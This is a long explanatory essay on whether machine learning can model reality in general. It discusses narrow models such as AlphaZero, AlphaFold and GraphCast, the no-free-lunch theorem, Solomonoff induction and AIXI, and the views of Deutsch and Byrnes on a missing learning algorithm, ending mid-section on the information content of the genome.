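# Can machine learning model reality in general? The dispute over whether an algorithm, data or computing power is missing

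## What a general model of the world would be, and the three things it could lack

In machine learning, a program learns from examples how to do a task instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many of its best-known successes each cover one narrow part of reality, such as a board game, the shapes of proteins or the next ten days of weather. People seem to learn more broadly. Someone who takes up sailing or starts work in a hospital soon forms a usable picture of how boats or wards behave, using the same brain as before. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning can do this too. Among those who think it cannot yet, some want a better learning method, some want more or different observations, and some expect more computing power to close most of the gap.

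A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A narrow model is accurate for only one restricted kind of input or task. A system is capable of general world-modelling if it can form accurate, usable models of new parts of reality without anyone redesigning it for each one. This is more modest than having one finished model of everything.

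### Three narrow models

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. The chess network takes in the last eight board positions and a few facts such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves and an estimate of the game's result. It has no input for the opponent's habits or anything else off the board, and the programmers supplied the rules for how each move changes the board. DeepMind used almost the same learning procedure for shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network because a shogi position does not fit the chess network's input.

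*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen in a protein from the order of its amino acids and the matching sequences of related proteins. In a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. But it doesn't model how proteins move. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and AlphaFold tends to give one stable shape. The review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that it predicts the closed form of the enzyme adenylate kinase accurately but misses the open one. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also covers proteins bound to other molecules, but according to *The fusion of artificial intelligence and omics*, its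 output is a snapshot of the bound state, without the transition that leads there.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents the weather model, which divides the globe into about a million grid points and stores 227 numbers for each, including temperature, wind and humidity at many altitudes. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours ago, then feeds its predictions back in as input until it reaches ten days. GraphCast is closer to a world model than AlphaFold because it predicts change. But it doesn't take actions as input, and its state doesn't include forest fires or ocean currents.

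A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples came from. GraphCast's is the weather of 1979 to 2017. A situation unlike those in training is out of distribution, and much of the dispute is about how systems behave in such situations.

### Compute, learning algorithm and observations

Any learned model requires a learning algorithm, data and compute. The algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a model. The data are the observations of the world available to that procedure. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

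Weather forecasting shows that more computing power can improve a model when more data does not. Conventional forecasts solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, and they improve when the computer gets bigger. Lam and colleagues point out that these forecasts do not improve when the archive of past weather grows, because the method has no direct way to use it; experts improve the equations and approximations by hand. Lam and colleagues instead trained a model, GraphCast, on 39 years of that archive, which took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips.

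AlphaZero needed no records of human play. It used 5,000 chips to generate 44 million games of chess against itself, which was possible only because the rules were already known. When the exact rules are known, computing power can generate data. Data on protein structures is harder to get. Each structure took months to years of laboratory work, and by 2021 laboratories had determined about 100,000 of them, out of billions of known sequences.

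### A falling ball

Suppose someone drops a ball 1,000 times on Earth, from heights of up to 20 metres, and records the height and time of each fall in a table. The simplest predictor is this table, used by looking up the height recorded for the nearest time. For 1.5 seconds, it correctly gives about 11 metres. For 4 seconds, it gives 20 metres, its largest entry, although the true distance is 78 metres, ignoring air resistance. The table is also wrong for the Moon, where a ball falls 1.8 metres in 1.5 seconds, because it still gives 11.

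The other predictor is the formula *h* = ½*gt*², where *h* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. One timed drop determines *g*. If a ball takes 1.01 seconds to fall 5 metres, then *g* = 2*h*/*t*², or about 9.8 metres per second squared. Each prediction after that takes three multiplications. For a fall of 4 seconds, the formula gives 78 metres. Adapting it to the Moon takes only one timed drop there, which changes *g* to 1.62. Engineers call this kind of estimation "system identification". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes it as estimating a system's dynamics from observed trajectories, and counts it among the predecessors of today's world models.

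Neither predictor lacks compute. Building the table takes many observations and hardly any learning, since its algorithm only stores what it receives. The formula needs only one observation because somebody already knew that distance grows with the square of time. A single drop fits *h* = *ct* or *h* = *ct*³ just as well. A learner without that knowledge would need drops from several heights and a preference for simple formulas over arbitrary curves. Such a preference is an inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes a learner favour some explanations of its data over others. A good inductive bias raises sample efficiency, meaning that the learner needs fewer examples to reach a given level of skill. Mathematicians measure this kind of simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A program that contains the formula can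 reproduce the table from the list of times and some small measurement errors, so it is much shorter than the table written out.

Predictions for the Moon would fail for a different reason, a lack of relevant data. An ideal learner that studied only the 1,000 drops would arrive at *h* = 4.9*t*². The table doesn't show that 4.9 is half of a quantity that varies from one planet or moon to another, and neither a faster computer nor another thousand drops in the same place would reveal it. The learner needs a drop somewhere else, or other evidence about gravity, such as the orbits of planets. Dropping a ball on purpose is an intervention, which means changing something to see what follows instead of only watching.

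Even the formula is narrow, since it fails for a feather in air, but it still seems to deserve the name "model" in a sense that the table does not. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could perfectly predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, but that calling this list a model of the game would be unhelpful. Their definition requires a simple mapping from the network's internal activity to the state of the world.

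Early evidence suggested that learned weather models might work like very large lookup tables. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. GraphCast forecast temperature better than the leading physics-based model at most lead times over 2020 as a whole. But the physics-based model was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every lead time, and the learned models' errors grew with the margin by which an event passed the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns. They expected probabilistic models, which forecast a range of outcomes, to have similar trouble.

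Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) contradicted that expectation for heat within the year. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, they found that probabilistic learned models beat the European forecasting centre's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat in all regions and at all lead times considered. They attribute the earlier result to comparing single forecasts that aim at different quantities. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes among them. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports an advantage for probabilistic systems on most variables, even beyond local records. Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best learned model predicted the positions of about 90% of 41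 storms more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but still tended to underestimate their peak winds.

So these models have learned something that applies beyond the local record, though it is less clear that they have gone beyond their training distribution as a whole. The training data cover the globe, and a heat record in one country may resemble ordinary weather in another. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

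### What any computer can express

Any general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can run any program that another computer can run. This property, called computational universality, goes back to a 1936 proof by the mathematician Alan Turing. Hardware therefore limits a model's speed and size, but not which models the machine can express. An office computer from the 1990s could produce the same forecast as GraphCast, which contains 36.7 million adjustable numbers, given enough disks and time.

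If existing machines can already express an accurate model of anything that a program can imitate, one could argue that people lack only the program. A program is information, so the obstacle to general world-modelling would be missing information, which a bigger data centre would not supply. This argument assumes that a program can imitate the physical world. Li and colleagues adopt that assumption for convenience, and many researchers share it.

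Even if the assumption is granted, the conclusion does not follow, because a program may be too slow to be useful. If the old computer runs a million times slower than the chip on which GraphCast takes a minute, its ten-day forecast takes almost two years. Protein researchers have long tried to simulate the physics of folding directly, and Jumper and colleagues list the "computational intractability of molecular simulation" among the reasons why this proved so hard even for moderate-sized proteins. Planning has the same difficulty. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the absurdity of planning a holiday by working out 800 million muscle activations in advance. People plan with many models at different levels of detail, Russell says, which keeps the calculation manageable.

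Finding the right program also takes computing power. There are 2³⁰⁰ strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no learner can try every program of even that length. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes the limit on computing power in its definition of a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with finite computing resources.

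### Two meanings of "informational"

People who call the problem informational may mean that the existing observations are sufficient, but nobody has found the algorithm that can learn what they contain. In that case, the remedy is research. Or they may mean that no method could succeed with the existing observations, so more must be collected with sensors and experiments.

One way to tell a missing method from inadequate data is to imagine a perfect learner given the same data as the system that failed. If the perfect learner succeeds, the system lacked a method. If it also fails, the data were inadequate. The table's error at 4 seconds is a failure of method, because the 1,000 drops contain the pattern that would correct it, while its error on the Moon is a failure of data. AlphaFold's trouble with moving proteins looks more like a failure of data, because the structures it was trained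 on are mostly static. When Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, told Brodsky that "we don't yet know how" to build AIs that develop their own world models, he was describing a missing method.

In practice the test is hard to run, because no perfect learner exists and because algorithms, data and computing power can partly replace one another. A learner with a better inductive bias needs fewer observations, and AlphaZero used computing power to make up for a lack of games. So when adding data improves a model, a better algorithm might have achieved the same improvement without it.

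### An old and contested term

Russell responded to the recent excitement about world models by saying that AI has used them "since the 1950s". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea back further, to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism could carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a simulated table of blocks. *Business World Model* (2026) includes in its history of the idea the work of Fikes and Nilsson, who in 1971 encoded actions as operators with preconditions and effects. These handwritten models worked poorly in realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best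 model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn the model from data.

Researchers still disagree about what "world model" means. Zhu calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a stricter definition, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), which requires the representations to be persistent, stable and updatable. The survey *World Models* (2026) proposes separating models that predict the results of actions from generators of realistic video, which need not be controllable. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) finds a common core among differing definitions: an internal representation that captures how an environment changes and how actions affect it. The definition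 given earlier follows that core. The choice of definition matters because a large language model (LLM) may have a world model by Zhu's standard but not by Marcus's. An LLM is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further on tasks.

Some theorists object to the aim of building a general model of the world because they think no system can model everything. Others usually answer them by citing an idealised universal predictor. Those who accept the aim disagree about whether the main thing missing is a learning algorithm, computing power, or data from observations and experiments. Still others think capable systems, including LLMs, already contain world models. These views lead to different predictions about how systems handle unfamiliar tasks and the physical world, and about how much past progress came from hardware.

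## The view that no system can model everything, and the universal predictor that answers it

A general model of the world might be impossible for reasons unrelated to today's algorithms, data or computers. One argument for this is a theorem about learning, and another is that mathematics cannot capture minds, societies and other complex systems. The usual answer to both is a predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It eventually learns any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can run it.

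### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a result now called a no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for tasks with two possible answers. Every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples.

For example, suppose three mushrooms, A, B and C, are each either edible or poisonous, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict C. If A and B are both edible, two labellings remain, one with C edible and one with C poisonous. The learner has seen the same labels in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is right in one and wrong in the other. The same happens for each of the other three combinations of A and B, so any learner is right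 in four of the eight cases. A learner that expects C to resemble A and B does no better than one that expects the opposite.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved a related theorem in 2014, which says that for every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. This theorem doesn't involve an average.

These results seem to rule out a general learner because Wolpert's average treats all labellings as equally likely, and almost all of them have no pattern. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits to write out. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs of 980 bits or less, so fewer than one list in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list. If all labellings really were equally likely, the labels of A and B would be no evidence about C, and people could not learn anything either.

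Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should not influence how people build models, because real data are nothing like a random draw from all possible data. The theorems establish that every learner needs an inductive bias, but they don't settle whether a single bias could suit most of the reality people encounter.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly intelligent as a person, is mathematically impossible. The computer scientist William Rapaport sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence would be to emulate the brain in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will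 do. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can model a complex system in that way.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that complex systems include brains and also shape the surroundings in which any machine would have to act. They think two features put such systems beyond statistical modelling. The systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averages over time or space lose information, just as the average of many careers may not resemble any one person's career. They are also non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, as a quarrel between neighbours can depend on a remark from ten years ago. Landgrebe and Smith therefore think that no fixed distribution exists from which to sample adequate training data for conversation, and that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality".

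Rapaport replies that the book sometimes uses "cannot" to mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, and sometimes to mean that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, which they compare to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book, which often refers only to "existing" or "known" mathematics. When Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics might help, they answer that it would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He also notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of complex systems describes those systems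 as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

His other main objection is that a model doesn't have to be complete. People have only partial models of the same complex world, and they mostly manage. A balloonist needs the temperature and pressure of the air in the balloon, not the position of every molecule, which would only get in the way. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks fewer serious accidents would be enough.

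Rapaport's reply seems decisive on the lack of a proof, but weaker on whether partial models will be good enough, since he grants that this depends entirely on how large the gap between model and world may be. One of the book's examples is also less convincing now. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport, writing in July 2023, thought that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he denied that it understood what it said.

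### What chaos rules out

The remark about exponential deviation describes a real feature of chaotic systems, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially and soon lead to quite different outcomes. Chaos would limit prediction even on an infinitely fast computer. But Rapaport takes the remark to be about computing time, and answers that very hard classes of problem still contain easy cases.

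A marker sits on a circular track one kilometre long. Every minute it jumps to twice its distance from the starting line, measured round the track, so a marker at 300 metres goes to 600 and then to 200. The rule fits on one line, but an error of one millimetre in measuring the marker's initial position grows to about a metre after ten minutes and about a kilometre after twenty, making the forecast worthless. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten minutes.

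No person or machine could do better with the same measurement. Yet someone who knows the rule can forecast the marker's position to within about 35 metres for a quarter of an hour. They also know that, from almost any starting point, the marker will spend about half of its time in each half of the track. But even with a perfect model of how the system changes, they can't predict where the marker will be in an hour.

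A general modeller should therefore be judged by how close its probabilities come to the best that anyone could give from the same observations, not by whether it can make exact long-range predictions. Weather forecasters deal with chaos by giving probabilities for a range of outcomes, and people do something similar in conversation. A competent speaker knows roughly what a question will lead to, though no one can predict an hour's talk word for word.

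### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor meets that standard in the long run, for any source of data whose probabilities a program can calculate. Its task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. This covers a great deal, since text, pictures and temperature records can all take that form. The method has four steps:

1. Take every program that some chosen general-purpose computer can run.
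2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the data seen so far.
3. Give each of these a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits. This is the chance that *l* tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program, so each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the total weight of all the programs kept. The result is the probability that the next symbol is 1.

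*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the total weight for data *x* as ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p*.

The predictor keeps every program that fits the data but gives much more weight to shorter ones. Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 25 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only 1s (both lengths are invented). The shorter program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a probability of about 99.997% that the next symbol is 0. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and the predictor relies on the longer one.

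Solomonoff proved that this works well. Let μ stand for the true probabilities of the source, which the predictor doesn't know, and *K*(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates them. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of the next symbol, and square it. Over an infinite number of steps, the expected total of these squared errors is at most

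(ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ),

or about 0.35 × *K*(μ), plus a constant that doesn't depend on μ.

If a source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, leaving the constant aside. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can expect to make errors of that size or larger on no more than about 35,000 occasions, however long it runs. For a source of 2,000 bits, the limit only doubles, to about 70,000, although there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many possible sources. The experience needed to learn a world therefore grows in proportion to the length of its shortest description, not to the number of possible worlds.

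The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. A predictor given data only on balls falling on Earth may do well for a million steps and then fail when the data switch to the Moon. It would then correct itself quickly, but it can't make up for data it hasn't received.

### Which kind of simplicity?

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to Solomonoff's predictor. If every sequence were equally likely, it would be right half the time, like any other predictor. It does better only under the assumption that a computable process generates the data. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls this assumption very general but hard to evaluate, because it amounts to a claim about nature as a whole.

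The predictor also depends on the choice of computer. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of the program that does the imitating. For any two given computers, this difference matters less as the data grows, but it can matter enormously for a short sequence, because someone could build a computer on which the program for "01 five times, then only 1s" is a single bit long. The philosopher and AI researcher Michael Bennett (2025) argues in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that, with the right choice of computer, any program can count as optimal on a well-known measure of intelligence based on program length.

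So a preference for short programs is useful only if the data people care about are simple in a way that ordinary learners can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues tested this in several ways, first by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from a public repository. A network that predicts labels well lets them be stored in fewer bits, because only its mistakes and uncertain cases need many bits. Even with the bits for the network itself included, most of the label sets shrank to well below their original size, which would be extraordinarily unlikely for random labels.

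The researchers then took a kind of network designed for images and trained it on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures should have been a handicap, but it still predicted new cases well. The researchers could account for most of its performance with a mathematical guarantee based on its training errors, the number of examples and how far the trained network can be compressed.

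Language models showed the same preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer expressions, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. Even before training, when its parameters were still random, the earlier model GPT-2 favoured simple repeating sequences, and training strengthened this preference.

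These results suggest that one broad bias can serve many subjects, which is what a general learner needs. But they probably make the world look simpler than it is, because people collect and label data where they expect to find a pattern. A preference for short descriptions also doesn't guarantee that a network can use them. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the network design behind most language models, do a limited amount of calculation for each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well. On problems with a recursive structure, transformers tend to learn shortcuts instead.

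Sterkenburg is more sceptical about the link with Solomonoff. He discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues of small networks that compute yes-or-no functions. When the researchers set the networks' numbers at random, the networks computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A function's frequency was roughly proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is a measure of its complexity from a common compression method. Sterkenburg thinks this finding may be significant, but not because it brings the networks close to a universal ideal, since any predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's with a suitable choice of computer. For him, the important question is which bias a network has and what kinds of data that bias suits. Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that it suits many kinds, but the question remains open for subjects they did not test.

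### Why no computer can run it

Solomonoff's method requires the weight of every program that fits the data. Some programs run for a very long time before they print their next symbol, and others never print one. No general procedure can tell these apart, so a computer that waits for all of them may run forever. It could stop early and use only the programs that have finished, but there would be no way to tell how much weight the remaining programs would add.

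No computable predictor, however clever, can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the next symbol to be the one the predictor gives the lower probability, based on the symbols so far. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half.

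Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that every computable predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself. The program that produces this sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its answers. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more, so a very powerful predictor can't be a short program, even with unlimited time and data.

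Legg also proved that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. He estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of logic and computer, and concluded that the search for very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

Another of Legg's results greatly weakens this argument against a simple algorithm for general learning. The sequences that no simple predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. If some program can produce the *n*th symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on, one short, fixed predictor will eventually learn that sequence. This predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and bases its prediction on the first one that fits the symbols seen so far. By the 100th symbol, the limit of 2ⁿ steps is already about 10³⁰, which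 is enough for almost any process that a real computer could simulate.

Legg's simple predictor may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the 101st symbol in a sequence. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years to do this.

### From prediction to action

A general model of the world should also cover the results of a system's own actions. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to this case and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. To model its surroundings, it considers every program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. It keeps the programs that match everything so far and weights each by 2⁻ˡ, as before. It then finds the plan with the highest total reward on a weighted average across these programs, takes the plan's first action, and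 repeats the process.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Part of Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to AIXI, since the expected total squared error of its predictions about the results of its actions is still finite. For pure prediction, Hutter also gives a limit on the losses from acting on wrong predictions, but he notes that no similar limit can hold for agents whose actions change their surroundings. A system that only predicts can improve after a mistake, but an agent's action can remove its chance to learn. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops for good before it can discover that it should have recharged. He therefore thinks a robot in the real world can't start from nothing and needs some built-in abilities, as animals do.

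AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, is uncomputable, so Hutter designed a version that a computer could run in principle. This version, AIXI*tl*, competes only with programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Before it starts, it searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. To choose each action, it runs all the programs it found. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

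There are about 2ˡ programs of up to *l* bits, and each may run for *t* steps, so every action takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps. In an earlier account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter considered whether an agent could match every program that runs in time *t* while using only time *t*. He thought that such an agent might not exist, and settled for one slower by a constant factor of 2ˡ.

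For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen letters of text, the factor is roughly 10³⁰. A computer running a billion billion of these programs per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. The initial search through proofs takes even more computation. A 100-bit program is also tiny compared with GraphCast, which has millions of adjustable numbers and models only the weather.

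### A known recipe that nobody can afford

These results make the impossibility case harder to defend. If some program of limited length and speed could model the world as well as people do, then AIXI*tl*, itself a short program, could match it given enough time. Hutter acknowledges an exception for programs that act well but can't prove that their estimates are sound. Even so, to show that general world-modelling is impossible for machines, one would have to show that no such program exists, not just that nobody knows how to write it. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown this.

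The results also complicate the claim that an algorithm is missing. With unlimited computing power, an algorithm that has been public since 2000 would be enough. Researchers lack a tractable algorithm, one that finds good models without trying nearly every program. No computer that anyone is likely to build would make the existing algorithm tractable. Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only ten bits longer. For other algorithms, tractability can depend on the machine as well as the method. An algorithm that needs a month in a modern data centre would have been useless in 1990.

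Code-breaking is a case where computing power is missing, rather than data or, strictly speaking, an algorithm. In RSA encryption, anyone may know the public key, which is the product of two large prime numbers, but whoever finds the two primes can read the messages. The key already determines the primes, so no more data is needed, and a very short program can find them by trying every possible factor. Hutter points out that AIXI would therefore find decryption easy, meaning that it would need very little experience to learn it. On a real computer, the same program would run for longer than anyone could wait. Hutter regards this separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the main insights of his theory.

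Some researchers treat Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard for practical systems to approach. Sterkenburg doubts that it offers much guidance. Any computable approximation loses the guarantee that made the predictor attractive, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another in the short run. He recommends that researchers think hard about which inductive biases their learning algorithms have, and which they should have.

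## The view that a learning algorithm is missing

Researchers who think the missing piece is a tractable learning algorithm cite the human brain as the main evidence that one exists. They disagree about whether philosophy, neuroscience or ordinary engineering is most likely to lead to it.

### Deutsch on creating explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made an early case for this view in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He argues that a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including the brain, so AGI must be possible. Yet he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Computers had become enormously faster since Turing's time, so slow hardware seems an unlikely explanation. Deutsch blames a mistaken theory of knowledge.

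In Deutsch's account, people can create new explanations and other known systems can't. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people develop theories by guessing, looking for errors in their guesses and keeping what survives, rather than by deriving them from repeated observations. Deutsch had seen thousands of dates, all in years beginning with 19, but he wasn't surprised when years began with 20, because he knew how people count years. A learner that only extended the pattern would have been wrong.

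Deutsch also thinks programmers can't specify this ability in the usual way, by stating which outputs are correct, as they would for a program that converts temperatures. A programmer couldn't list the acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, without already having found them. Deutsch concludes that researchers must understand how people create explanations before they can program a machine to do it.

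Participants in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that learning from past data doesn't have to be so naive. A program that has seen only the years 1990 to 1999 has no basis for predicting 2000, but one that has seen every year from 1900 can detect how the digits count up. Solomonoff's predictor would weigh that hypothesis along with all the others. To explain dark matter, a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data, without a list of acceptable answers. "Creativity is just search," one participant wrote. Another answered that defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms isn't very useful.

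The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that random search is far too slow and that nobody had a fast way to find good hypotheses. They differ mainly over whether solving this requires a better philosophy or better engineering.

Deutsch thinks the missing idea could be small. He argues that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough".

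This doesn't follow, as another participant pointed out. Suppose intelligence requires four components and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth would explain why people are more intelligent, but it would be useless alone, and engineers who start with a computer instead of a chimpanzee would have to supply all four. Human brains may also work much like those of other apes, with people being better at passing on what they discover. Chimpanzees have used spears to hunt bush babies, for example, but their new techniques don't seem to last.

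Deutsch treats the ability to explain as something people have in full. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether that could be true of the more than one in five American adults who, according to a national survey, can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. If they couldn't, the ability may come in degrees, and machines might acquire it gradually.

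The progress of LLMs poses a problem for Deutsch's view. He said that treating AGI as a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the body's humours. Yet LLMs learn in roughly this way, and they now write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarises a later talk in which Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On that account, nothing LLMs achieve can count against his view, but this also makes the view hard to test.

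### Byrnes on the human cortex

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gave a version of the argument in June 2025 that relies on neuroscience more than philosophy. It has five premises:

1. People can do things that no AI system can do alone. Byrnes's example is starting a company and building it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year. Some algorithm must therefore be able to do this.
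2. Human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections.
3. The design of the whole brain fits in the genome, which has only about 25,000 genes and also has to describe the rest of the body. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
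4. The same design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.
5. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers. A complete and correct theory would allow programmers to build a simulation with the abilities of the cortex, but the existing simulations are toys.

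Byrnes concludes that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that a compact and much more powerful learning algorithm has yet to be found. He guesses that the right one could match a person's ability and speed on about one consumer graphics card, even when learning from scratch. He expects somebody to find it in "probably 5 to 25 years", but hopes it takes longer because he thinks the algorithm would be extremely dangerous.

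The fourth premise is weaker for farming than for rockets. One commenter cited the anthropologist James C. Scott, who describes how hunter-gatherers burned land and encouraged useful plants long before anyone farmed. But rocket designers also relied on books, schools and centuries of other people's discoveries. Byrnes can answer that people produced all of those too, without help from any other intelligent species. Still, he has shown only that a very large number of brains working over thousands of years is sufficient, not that one brain is.

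### What fits in 775 megabytes

A calculation makes the third premise more exact. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of DNA letters. Each pair has four possible values, so it takes 2 bits to record. The whole genome therefore takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, which is roughly the capacity of a compact disc. This has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain.

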